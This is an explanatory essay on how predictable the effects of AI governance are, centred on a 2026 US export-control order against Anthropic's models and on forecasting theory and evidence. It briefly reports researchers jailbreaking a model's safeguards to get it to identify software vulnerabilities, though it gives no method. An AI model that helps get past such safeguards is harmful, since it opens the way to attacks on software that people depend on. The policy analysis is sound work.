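# How predictable are the effects of AI governance, and how can policy be designed when they are not?

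## What must be predicted when a rule for AI is proposed

AI governance consists of the laws, agreements and working habits that governments, companies and others use to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it now concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few companies that build them. Anyone who proposes a rule for such models predicts, often without writing it down, that the rule will change how companies or users act and that the benefits will outweigh the drawbacks. How accurate such predictions can be matters for design, because a rule that depends on a particular forecast will fail if that forecast is wrong.

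### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the US company Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners for defensive security work. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic understood the letter to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from access to either model, including its own foreign employees (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

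According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time, so it shut out all users. On 26 June the department let a list of trusted partners back onto Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July.

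An institution here is a set of rules in use that shapes what people and organisations do, whether or not it is law. An intervention is a deliberate change to an institution, such as a new law, order, standard or agreement. An outcome is a result that somebody cares about, intended or not. The June order was an intervention. It changed a largely unwritten institution, under which American developers released models when they judged them ready, after any government testing they had agreed to.

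That institution did not fully return to its earlier state. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had attached conditions to the models' return, which *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists. Anthropic was to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, and the department could reimpose the controls if the company fell short. *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) described the result as in effect a licensing regime whose existence officials deny. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the models' return had restored the earlier status quo, which was about right only for the products on sale. A forecaster who followed only the legal text would have recorded an 18-day intervention with no lasting effect.

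### Five links between a proposal and its result

Predicting the effect of a proposed AI rule requires predicting five things: whether it will be adopted, how it will be worded, whether people will comply, how their behaviour will change and what the final outcome will be. Each has its own causes, and knowing how one turns out helps predict the next less than people might expect.

Whether a rule will be adopted can be hard to predict, as the June order extending US export controls to advanced AI models shows. Until then, the controls had mainly targeted chips and other hardware, as Martin (2026) noted in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, adds that the department had published three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software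 did not count as an export, and that a bill to extend its powers to remote access was still pending in Congress. Someone forecasting from these legal precedents would have thought the order unlikely. Forecasters also had little process to watch. Kalshi, a prediction market, recounts press reports that Amazon's chief executive telephoned officials on a Thursday, and the letter went out the next day. The official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that the order had no interagency review and needed none, S&P Global (2026) reported.

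The effects of a rule also depend on its wording. The letter, in the passage that News Times (2026) reprinted from a Bloomberg story, required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national access, though headlines called this a ban. Most of the effect came from using nationality as the criterion. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, whereas online services routinely block users by location, so a rule about users *located* abroad might have left most American customers unaffected. When a rule is vague, one must instead predict how companies will interpret it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not specify what adequate mitigation of a risk is, and *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) points out that this gives power to the companies being regulated.

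In June, Anthropic complied fully and went well beyond what the letter demanded. A forecaster could have correctly predicted that Anthropic would comply and still been wrong about who would lose access. The obvious inference was that foreigners would lose access and Americans would keep it, but this was wrong because of a practical detail about identity checks.

Four days after the order, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reported two analysts' forecasts of how behaviour would change. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group expected companies and governments to explore models from outside the United States. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research expected a boost for Chinese open-source models, which users can download and run themselves. Two weeks later, Kahn reported that many more American businesses were talking about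 open models, which fits the forecasts so far.

The traffic figures are harder to interpret, because both companies launched models around the time of the order. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal site, used data from OpenRouter, a platform through which developers reach many companies' models. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of the order to 17.6% two weeks later, while the share of GLM, the model family of the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from zero to 6.7%. (The post's own daily counts put GLM's starting point nearer 1 or 2%.) The post concludes that GLM took Anthropic's share, but GLM seems to have gained a good deal from other Chinese developers, since the combined share of the five in the post's table fell from 67.6% to 65.8%. Z.ai also launched a new model, GLM-5.2, within days of the order, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, and Anthropic's share in the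 starting week had benefited from the Fable 5 launch.

The move towards Chinese models was also well under way before June. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that their share has been above 30% every week since 8 February, up from an average of 11% the year before, and attributes the rise to price. Its figures are much lower than the post's, so the two counts must differ in method. Neither count isolates the effect of the order.

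The last link is the final outcome, which the order was meant to change. Lutnick's letter, as reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), cited a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Nobody could use them through Anthropic's services during the 18 days they were offline, but there is little evidence about whether the order reduced the risk beyond that. Anthropic, an interested party, found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in the Amazon report. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, complained in mid-July that the government had still not officially explained why it imposed the restrictions or why it lifted them. Compliance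 with the order was perfect, yet its effect on the risk remains unclear. This illustrates the argument in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) that evaluators of AI policy should look past compliance to shifts in markets, in decision-making and in who bears the risk.

### Right at one link, wrong at the next

Two prediction markets supply a small and rather neat example. In mid-June, traders on Polymarket put the chance that the government would rescind the order by 30 June at 49%, according to CryptoSlate's *Will the US government rescind its ban on all foreign use* (2026). Traders on Kalshi put the chance that Anthropic would restore access before 1 July at 57%. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, so the first event happened on its last possible day and the second missed by one. Somebody who correctly foresaw the repeal and took access to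 follow at once would have lost the second bet. (One event cannot show whether a price of 49% or 57% was a good one, and the Polymarket figure came from only 93 traders.)

Errors also accumulate along the chain. Suppose a forecaster has an 80% chance of being right at each link, given that the earlier links went as expected. The chance of being right at all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. This slightly understates the rule's chance of reaching its aim, since it can do so by a route that nobody planned. For example, Lutnick demanded licence applications in his letter, but in the following weeks Anthropic produced a new safety filter and a set of promises.

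Predicting whether a policy will be adopted is therefore different from predicting what it will do. *GPS-Bench* (2026), which presents a simulator of companies, citizens and governments, treats whether a proposal becomes law as a separate question. It bases the answer mainly on how much the public worries about a harm and how much the measure would cost industry, with little weight given to technical merit. This may describe legislation fairly well, but it would have been little help in predicting an order that a few officials settled within about a day. The paper recommends its simulator for scenario analysis and explicitly not for prediction.

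Adoption is also much easier to score. It either happens by a date or it doesn't, and everyone can see which. The effect of a rule is a difference between two worlds:

effect = *Y*(with the rule) − *Y*(without the rule)

where *Y* is the outcome of interest, say the number of successful attacks that used a given model. Only one of the two terms ever becomes observable. The OpenRouter figures show Anthropic's share with the order in place, and no one has the figures for a June in which Z.ai launched its model and Fable 5 stayed online. Some forecasts never reach even this stage, because their condition does not come about. Anthropic warned on 12 June that the government's standard, if applied to the whole industry, would essentially halt all new releases. The government did press OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at first, as Wingrove and Metz (2026), in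 *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported, but it never applied the standard across the board, and so the warning remains untested.

A common shortcut for the missing term is to assume that everyone goes on behaving as before except where the rule directly forbids it. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) argues that this static analysis systematically underestimates how far people adapt, and AI involves many companies and public bodies that may adapt. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build leading models in the United States; DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are among their Chinese rivals; and Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the cloud services through which many customers reach a model. The US Commerce Department controls exports and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. The White House issues executive orders, including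 one in June 2026 that set up a voluntary scheme for government review of new models for up to 30 days before release. Congress and the states pass laws, and Illinois, Bailey notes, became the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. The European Union has its AI Act, and the United Kingdom has an AI Security Institute that tests safeguards before launch. Companies also make their own commitments. In September 2026, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) records, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to do the same.

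### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Economists and decision theorists have long distinguished some of the ways forecasts can fall short. *AI under great uncertainty* (Nordström, 2021) traces the basic distinction, between risk and uncertainty, to the economist Frank Knight in 1921. Risk means that the decision-maker knows the probabilities of the possible outcomes, while uncertainty means that the probabilities are unknown or do not exist.

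The new filter on Fable 5 is a case of risk. Anthropic reports that it blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, so a person who tries that technique a hundred times should expect to get past the filter less than once on average, provided the attempts resemble those in the company's tests. Knightian uncertainty applies to whether anyone will find a *universal* jailbreak for Fable 5, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, within a year of its release. The possible outcomes are known, but there is no long run of similar models from which to work out a frequency. People can still estimate a probability, as the traders did for the repeal, but that estimate is a judgement on which sensible people may differ widely.

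Deep uncertainty is worse, because the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how things work, how probable the outcomes are or how to value them. (Nordström prefers the term "great" uncertainty, and includes cases where even the options and the limits of the problem are unclear.) The risk of human extinction from AI is a stark example. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on stress-testing alignment at Anthropic, put it above 10% within a decade, according to *Who Can Say No?*. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, whom *Quantitative Analysis* quotes on the June order, dismisses such warnings as fearmongering. More data of the usual kind might not settle this, because the two sides disagree about which data are relevant. Even if they agreed on a probability, they could still differ over how much delay in a useful technology it would justify.

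Nordström argues that AI policy falls into this last category for three reasons: AI has no settled definition, even a system's designers find its consequences hard to foresee, and the technology moves faster than the rules. Some of this uncertainty will not shrink with time or research. More facts reduce uncertainty about the state of the world, but they help much less with uncertainty about what is possible or what one values. The argument concerns narrow AI in public services. For frontier models, the first reason looks weaker, since an order can name its target, as Lutnick's did, but the other two apply at least as strongly.

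Yet Nordström also says it is an exaggeration to call technology generally unpredictable. Engines and computer hardware improved fairly smoothly, and most of what people failed to foresee about the telephone or the internet was its effect on society. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Carrier, Nordström allows for foresight that is coarse-grained and open to correction. How coarse can a forecast be and still help someone write a rule?

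### What "well enough to design for" could mean

There are at least four answers to the question of what must be predicted. The most demanding is a point forecast, which estimates the size of an effect with an error small enough for the decision. For example, it might estimate that an order will reduce Anthropic's market share by three points, or that an audit rule will prevent a third of serious incidents. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires estimates like these.

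Ranking policy options requires predicting which would do best, but not by how much. In June, for example, an official might have compared an immediate cut-off, a deadline for Anthropic to fix the flaw, and doing nothing. Bailey proposes a ladder that sets a response in advance for each level of jailbreak severity. This assumes that policymakers can rank the possible responses at each level before a case arises.

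A forecaster can also settle for predicting the sign of an effect, meaning whether a rule will raise or lower an outcome compared with no rule at all. Even this is easy to get wrong when people adapt. An order that keeps an American model from foreign users reduces their access to that model, but if it also drives them to open models that no government can switch off, it could either increase or decrease the misuse of AI overall. A forecast of the sign is of little use unless it specifies the outcome and the period.

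The remaining standard is excluding disasters. The forecaster tries to show only that the rule keeps losses below some limit in every scenario worth taking seriously, without predicting the likely result. Many methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty start from a requirement like this.

The standards cannot be put in a single order from hard to easy. Accurate point forecasts for every option would give the ranking, and a ranking that includes "no rule" gives the sign. But none of these excludes a disaster, because the policy with the best average result can still carry a small chance of an intolerable one. Conversely, one can sometimes rule out a bad result while knowing very little else. Before 12 June, an official could have asked whether the order might cut off the defenders of American infrastructure from Mythos 5, the version Anthropic had built for them. The order did cut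 them off, for two weeks. The official could have foreseen this without estimating a probability, by finding out from Anthropic whether it could tell foreign users from American ones.

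## Arguments that the effects of rules cannot be fully predicted

An official needed one fact from one company to find out whether the June order would cut off American defenders. A full forecast of a rule's effects would require far more, and according to four well-known arguments, nobody can have everything it requires. The arguments concern the number of possible rules, the facts a forecaster would have to collect, the discoveries nobody has made yet, and the way people respond to rules and forecasts. Each rules out something different, so it is unhelpful to combine them, as people often do, into a general claim that society is too complex to predict.

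### The number of possible rules

Ostrom (1999), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, attacked the belief that a distant analyst can easily design good rules for a fishery, a forest or an irrigation system. Elinor Ostrom was a political scientist who studied how people govern the resources they share. Her article divides any recurring situation into seven parts: the participants, the positions they hold, the actions open to them, the possible outcomes, the links between actions and outcomes, the information people have, and the payoffs. The argument then runs:

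1. A change of rules works by altering one or more of the seven parts.
2. Even with only five possible changes for each part, there are 5⁷ = 78,125 combinations.
3. To know which combination is best, an analyst would have to work out how each one affects incentives, behaviour and outcomes, and the answers also vary with the place and the community.
4. Nobody has the time or resources to do this.
5. Therefore nobody can know that a proposed change is the best one, and every policy is an experiment that may fail.

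(The published article gives the number as 75,525, an arithmetic error that doesn't affect the argument.) Five is also a low figure. Ostrom counted at least 25 variants of the rules on who may use a resource, and over 100 of the rules on what users may do. Replacing two of the fives with 25 and 100 raises the total to about 7.8 million.

Ostrom calls a policy an "experiment" because it rests on a more or less informed guess, whether or not anyone has set up a control group. When a single authority governs everything, it usually tries the same guess everywhere at once, so one false assumption about how people will react can cause a very large disaster. The June order was this kind of experiment, because Anthropic shut out every user on the same day, which left nobody to compare them with.

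A designer could answer that a new rule only has to be an improvement, not the best possible rule. If the seven parts work more or less independently, one can try five changes to one part, keep whichever works best and go on to the next part, which takes 35 trials. If the parts interact only in pairs, there are 21 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 525 cases. A single computer could even get through all 78,125 combinations in under a day at one second each, but this would require a model that gave the right answer for each one.

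Ostrom's field evidence, however, suggests that the parts interact a good deal. Closing a forest for a season restricts what people may do, but it also makes monitoring easy, because anyone harvesting there during the closure is almost certainly breaking the rule. Ostrom also reports that no particular rule had a statistically positive relationship to performance, as one would expect if a rule's effect depends on the other rules around it, though small samples could produce the same result. In the June order, the effect of the rule about who could use the models likewise depended on what Anthropic could find out about its users.

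Still, Ostrom's claim that nobody can know "even whether a rule change will lead to an improvement" goes further than the count supports. The count shows only that nobody can find the best rule by checking them all. Whether a change will help is in doubt only if interactions are also strong, and their strength varies from case to case. In her own data, resources consistently did badly when they had no rule about who could use them, so there are decent grounds to expect a first such rule to help.

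### Facts that nobody can collect

The harder requirement is the model that gives the right answer for each case. Hayek (1974), in *The Pretence of Knowledge*, his Nobel lecture in economics, granted that computers could easily put data into a theory's formulae and derive a prediction. Friedrich Hayek thought the trouble lay in getting the data:

1. In some systems, what happens depends on how particular elements connect with one another, and not only on how common each kind of element is.
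2. In such a system, averages cannot stand in for facts about the individual elements, so a prediction of a specific event requires those facts.
3. A society is such a system, and its members each hold some of the facts, which no observer can bring together.
4. Therefore an observer can predict the general pattern of what will happen, but not specific events.

Hayek argues that prices, wages and much else in society cannot be predicted from frequencies alone. A motor insurer, by contrast, can set a premium from the frequency of crashes without knowing which drivers will crash. He compares an observer of society to someone watching a ball game between players of about equal skill. A spectator who knows the rules can soon tell what kinds of move to expect and what kinds not to. To predict the score, the spectator would need to know the state of each player's attention, perceptions, heart, lungs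 and muscles at every moment.

Hayek uses the term "pattern prediction" for a weaker kind of forecast, which describes the general kind of result but not its details or date. Such a forecast still has content because it can turn out false. His example is that a general rise in wages leads to unemployment if the money supply stays constant.

Ostrom describes what can happen when planners lack facts that local people have. A team of engineers from the Asian Development Bank recommended a large loan for an irrigation dam in Nepal's Chitwan valley. The team had not noticed that the farmers there already ran 85 irrigation systems, and that most of them were getting three irrigated crops a year.

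In *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024), Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, sides with Hayek and argues that artificial intelligence does not remove the difficulty of prediction. He argues that no AI could have predicted in 2006 that Barack Obama would win in 2008, or in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation. He attributes this to missing data rather than randomness, since too many factors matter and people influence one another. Some people think AI might remove the difficulty. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, quote the economist Daron Acemoglu asking whether Hayek would accept central planning if planners had vastly more computing power, and the legal scholar Feng Xiang claiming that AI offers, for the first time, a real alternative to market signals.

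The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* summarises the main evidence, a challenge in which 160 research teams applied machine learning to unusually rich data on families. The teams predicted what would happen to those families over the following year only slightly better than chance.

However, that result concerns individual lives, where Hayek would expect prediction to fail, and lawmakers seldom need to know what will happen to one household. Sunstein also concedes that AI may sometimes forecast better than people can, and that with rich enough data it might give an accurate range of probabilities even for a complex system. Such a range would turn Knightian uncertainty into risk, which is enough for many policies.

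*Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2020) distinguishes two obstacles. The first is a shortage of data. The paper cites a rule of thumb that a complex neural network needs about ten million labelled examples, whereas the US economy had supplied 292 reliable quarterly observations since 1947. This obstacle has shrunk. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) notes that in 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could already pick up new tasks from a few demonstrations. The second obstacle, which better models do not reduce, is that people who hold the relevant facts often have no reason to disclose them and sometimes could not put them into words.

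Hayek's argument applies more strongly to some forecasts about frontier AI than to others. Only a handful of companies build the leading models, so officials can ask them how they will comply, although companies facing regulation have reasons to slant their answers. Predicting how millions of users will behave is much closer to the problem Hayek described in markets. His theory is less helpful for predicting whether a government will adopt a rule. Wible (2025), reviewing a book that tries to extend the theory, judges that Hayek had little success in applying it to government.

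Hayek may also have been too optimistic about how much we could explain if we had all the facts. As *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* points out, his approach implies that a theory of a complex system may leave out too much to explain the system fully, even with complete data.

The same ignorance also has an upside for rule-makers. Mökander (2021) observes in *On the Limits of Design* that a designer depends on other people to use knowledge that the central authority lacks, as Anthropic did when it built its new safety filter.

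### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

Suppose a forecaster somehow had every fact that anyone knows today. The philosopher Karl Popper, in his book *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), gave a reason why this would still not be enough:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

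The premise about the growth of knowledge is the key step, as a commentary on Mises Wire says. The reasoning is that anyone who could state the content of next year's discovery today would already have made it.

But policymakers may need to predict only the pace of discovery, not its content. Kolt and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. They add that as developers increase a model's size, data and computation, its error in predicting text falls along a regular curve, which policymakers can plan around.

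But the curve does not predict what a model will be able to do, which is what most safety rules are about. Kolt and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The mathematician Terence Tao expected them to resist AI for at least several years. Previous models had solved 2% of them, but OpenAI's o3 soon solved over 25%. Researchers disagree about how sudden such jumps are. Kolt and colleagues liken them to water freezing, while LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues, in *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, note that some researchers doubt that abilities appear suddenly at all. A test that gives credit only for perfect answers can make steady progress look abrupt, but progress on FrontierMath was still faster than Tao had forecast.

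Some AI policy hardly depends on future knowledge. Whether Anthropic would obey the June order, and whom it would have to shut out, depended on technology that already existed. The same is true of whether companies will file the reports that a new law requires next year.

A rule's effect on risk is hard to predict. The new filter on Fable 5 will protect people only until somebody finds a way around it, and keeping an American model from foreign users achieves little if open models can soon do the same things. A compute threshold, which applies a rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, relies on training computation remaining a good indicator of ability. Reasoning models have already made it a less reliable indicator, because they gain new abilities from extra computation when answering.

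Popper's argument is therefore stronger for forecasts that cover longer periods or predict effects closer to the final outcome. Frontier AI is about the worst case for a forecaster because each new model, unlike an irrigation canal, is itself an advance in knowledge.

Popper thought social science could still be useful for policy by showing what a policy cannot achieve. One of his examples was that a government cannot introduce agricultural tariffs and reduce the cost of living at the same time.

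### People who respond to the rule

The remaining argument would apply even if knowledge stood still:

1. People decide what to do partly on the basis of what they expect from the authorities and from one another.
2. A new rule changes those expectations, and so can a published forecast.
3. Data from the past describe behaviour under the old rule and the old expectations.
4. Therefore a relationship that held in past data may fail once the new rule is in force.

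The sociologist Robert Merton made an early version of this argument in 1936, in an essay on the unanticipated consequences of action. Mica (2015), in *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, lists the sources of such consequences that this tradition recognises as ignorance, complexity, error, an overriding interest in immediate results, basic values, and public predictions. Public predictions differ from the other sources because they change what they describe. Merton later gave the name "self-fulfilling prophecy" to cases like a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, which leads depositors to withdraw their money until it does fail.

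A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Anthropic warned on 12 June that the government's standard would halt new releases across the industry. This would be an example if the warning helped dissuade officials from applying the standard widely, but that is speculation. Algorithms can also influence what they predict. Kolt and colleagues cite programs that do this with house prices.

The best-known version in economics is the Lucas critique, which comes from Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, a paper of 1976. Robert Lucas wrote the large economic models of the day in the form

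*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *θ*, *ε*ₜ)

where *y* is the state of the economy, *x* stands for outside influences including policy, *ε* is a random shock, and *θ* is a set of numbers estimated from past data, such as the share of any extra income that people spend. To compare policies, economists put different values of *x* into the model and kept *θ* fixed. But *θ* summarises people's decisions, and these depend on what people expect policy to be. A different policy can therefore change *θ*.

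A simplified version of Lucas's example about consumption shows how large the error can be. Suppose people spend 90% of any income they regard as lasting and save all windfalls, and that lasting changes account for two-thirds of the past variation in income. In the data, people will appear to spend 60% of extra income (0.9 × 2/3). A government that relies on this figure will expect any $100 tax cut to produce $60 of new spending, but a permanent cut will produce $90 and a one-off rebate will produce none.

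The 60% figure was a good forecast as long as incomes varied as they had before. Lucas therefore argued that a model's success in short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can evaluate a new policy.

Machine learning does not solve this problem. *The Unmodeled World* (2025) cites the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's point that a machine can learn only if there is a regularity to find and the context stays the same. If the Go champion Ke Jie could change the rules to allow captures only at the edges of the board, he would easily beat the program AlphaGo until it was retrained. A new law changes the context in the same way. For example, a model of how customers choose between AI companies, fitted to data from before June 2026, is based on the choices of people who had never seen a government order take a leading American AI model offline within hours.

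Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly observed that the more decisions depend on a social indicator, the more people will manipulate it and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to measure. A compute threshold, for example, gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Campbell's law is also a problem for treating policies as experiments, an idea for which Ostrom cites Campbell's earlier work. Officials whose careers depend on an experiment's result have a motive to tamper with the measurement.

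One answer is to model people's responses to policy as well. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* simulates policies on the assumption that people form their expectations rationally, and applies the method to existing models of the US economy. This seems to be the right kind of remedy, but according to Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, other economists had shown that it is vulnerable to the logic of Lucas's critique. People with rational expectations will also expect governments to change policy from time to time, and will act on that expectation before any change comes. Fernández-Villaverde likewise says that a proper model should include the probability that policymakers will change the rules. Since July 2026, for example, Anthropic has had to consider both the conditions it accepted and the chance that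 the Commerce Department will reimpose its controls.

The modelling therefore has no natural end, but the first step can still be useful. One round of modelling may be enough where people change their behaviour only a little. How much they change it is an empirical question, and Keynesian economists who tried to measure it doubted that such changes explained much of the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s.

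### Complexity theory and AI

Several recent papers bring these arguments together using the idea of complex adaptive systems, in which many different agents interact and adjust to one another, making the behavior of the whole hard to infer from the parts. LaForge and colleagues conclude that AI involves "irreducible uncertainty" about both the technology and its effects on society. Kolt and colleagues say that neither technologists nor policymakers can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do or what harm they will cause.

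Much of this restates Hayek and Lucas, but two points go further. One is that effects need not be proportional to causes. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* argues that a small change in regulation can cause a large shift in behaviour, while a great deal of compliance work may achieve very little. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* attributes this to feedback. People may compensate for a reform until they have cancelled it out, or a minor gap in the rules may compound into a systemic failure.

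Failures can also cascade. Kolt and colleagues describe how a power cut can bring down the internet, which then causes more power cuts. Many AI products run on the same few models, so one defect could appear in all of them at once, and an attack that works on one model may work on others with a similar design. A forecaster who treats failures as independent will badly underestimate the chance of a very large failure.

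Kolt and colleagues use this to argue for acting early on incomplete evidence. When a harm spreads exponentially, delay multiplies the damage, while the cost of early precautions often grows at a steady rate. If a harm doubles every week, waiting five weeks makes it 32 times as large, while five weeks of extra safeguards cost five times as much as one week of them.

The arithmetic is right, but it depends on predicting that the harm will spread in this way and that the effects of the precaution will not. The second prediction is unreliable in a system where small rule changes can have large effects. The June order was an early precaution based on a single report, and it cut off the people who were using Mythos 5 for defence. LaForge and colleagues warn that policymakers may panic over a new ability and regulate it in ways that lock in worse dangers. They also leave open whether complexity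 thinking can point to specific tools for governing AI. Complexity thinking is probably more useful as a list of ways a forecast can go wrong.

### What each argument leaves standing

The arguments cast more doubt on whether predictions can meet some of the four standards than others: giving a point forecast, ranking the options, identifying the sign of an effect, and ruling out disasters.

| Argument | Point forecast | Ranking | Sign | Excluding disasters |
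|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many possible rules (Ostrom) | Holds for any one rule | Fails for all possible rules, can hold for a short list | Holds unless the parts interact strongly | Holds |
| Facts nobody can collect (Hayek) | Fails for specific events | Fails where options differ only in detail | Holds where theory gives a direction | Holds where the general pattern rules the disaster out |
| Future knowledge (Popper) | Fails where the outcome depends on discoveries | Fails in the same cases | Fails in the same cases | Fails for dangers nobody can yet describe |
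| Responses (Merton, Lucas, Goodhart, Campbell) | Fails if it rests on past data alone | Fails if it rests on past data alone | Fails if the response can outweigh the direct effect | Holds if the rule is safe under the worst response |

A rule's effect can keep the same sign even when people respond strongly to it. Suppose an order cuts off everyone who misuses a certain model, a share *s* of them move to open models, and each then does *r* times as much harm as before. Total harm falls as long as *s* × *r* is less than 1. If half of them move and do one and a half times the harm, the total falls by a quarter, but if they do three times the harm, it rises by half. An official who only wants to know whether harm will fall does not have to forecast either number, but does need good reason to think that their product is below 1.

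Popper's argument does the most damage to the exclusion of disasters, which is otherwise the most robust of the four standards. A test against every plausible scenario cannot include one that depends on an undiscovered technique. Anthropic can therefore check that its filter stops the attack in the Amazon report, but it cannot rule out that somebody will invent a different attack next year.

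## How accurate forecasts of policy have been

If Ostrom, Hayek, Popper and Lucas are right, forecasts of the exact size of a policy's effect should often be wrong, while forecasts of its direction should be somewhat more accurate. Testing this requires cases where someone recorded a forecast beforehand and someone later measured the result. Such cases are scarce, and hardly any concern AI rules. The best come from environmental regulation and from government experiments with letters and emails.

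### What regulations cost

US agencies must estimate the cost of every major rule before issuing it, but they generally don't have to check the estimate afterwards. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) covers 25 rules for which somebody, usually an independent researcher, had worked out the actual cost. Eighteen were federal rules on pollution or workplace safety, four came from California and three came from abroad. The paper counts an estimate as accurate if the actual figure fell within the estimate's stated error range or within 25% of the estimate.

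| What the agency forecast | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

By a fairly generous standard, the agencies got the total cost right for 5 of the 19 rules with a clear answer. (The paper's abstract says total cost was underestimated for six rules, but six is the figure for unit costs.) Forecasts of total cost improved somewhat. All five federal estimates from before 1981 were too high, compared with 5 of the 11 later ones with a clear answer.

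Many estimates were too high because people found cheaper ways to comply. In 1986, when the US government first estimated the cost of phasing out the gases that damage the ozone layer, nobody had a commercial process for making the substitute HFC-134a. Five years later, most new American cars used it in their air conditioners. This is an example of Popper's problem, that we cannot predict what we will later discover. Agencies cannot easily avoid it, because they often have to show that some existing technology can meet the rule. In other cases people adapted in simpler ways. Officials expected a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but the farmers took precautions and had to destroy three.

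Other rules cost less than expected because they achieved less. Steel companies spent far less than forecast on a 1976 standard for coke ovens, mainly because many did not fully comply. For vehicle inspections, the US Environmental Protection Agency forecast the cost of repairs fairly accurately but greatly overestimated how much the repairs would reduce emissions.

Policy designers can still make use of a forecasting error that usually goes in one direction. The agencies overestimated costs for seven of the eight rules that relied on economic incentives, such as tradable permits, which let companies look for the cheapest solution. Harrington and colleagues suspect that some rules turned out cheap partly because delays before they took effect allowed time for innovation. The June order's 90-minute deadline left no time to innovate.

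The sample is small and not random. Economists like to study tradable permits, and several rules that experts recommended were left out for lack of data. The "actual" cost is itself an estimate, since it depends on what companies would have spent without the rule. More than two decades later, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) drew on peer-reviewed studies of just 13 significant rules.

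### How people respond

Randomised trials largely remove the problem of the missing comparison, because a control group shows what happens without the policy. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) draws on all the trials run by two US "nudge units", government teams that try to change behaviour with measures such as reminders and simpler letters, without forbidding any option or changing its price much. After exclusions, the sample was 126 trials on more than 23 million people. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, from a base of about 17%.

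Forecasters expected a larger effect, with a median forecast of 4 points and a mean of 5.8, so they had the direction right but overestimated the size by a factor of about three or four. They had accurately forecast the average effect in academic journals, which was 8.7 points, and DellaVigna and Linos suspect that the forecasters extrapolated too much from that literature. Small trials that find no effect tend to stay unpublished, and in the later version of the paper DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between the journal and government results to this selection. Predictions of an AI rule's effect could be too high for the same reason if they are based on published successes.

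Nudge practitioners had a median forecast of 1.95 points. The paper calls them almost perfectly calibrated, which slightly overstates their accuracy (they would narrowly fail the 25% test for regulatory costs), but they were far closer than everyone else. This is probably because they see how trials like these turn out, and nobody has comparable experience with frontier AI rules.

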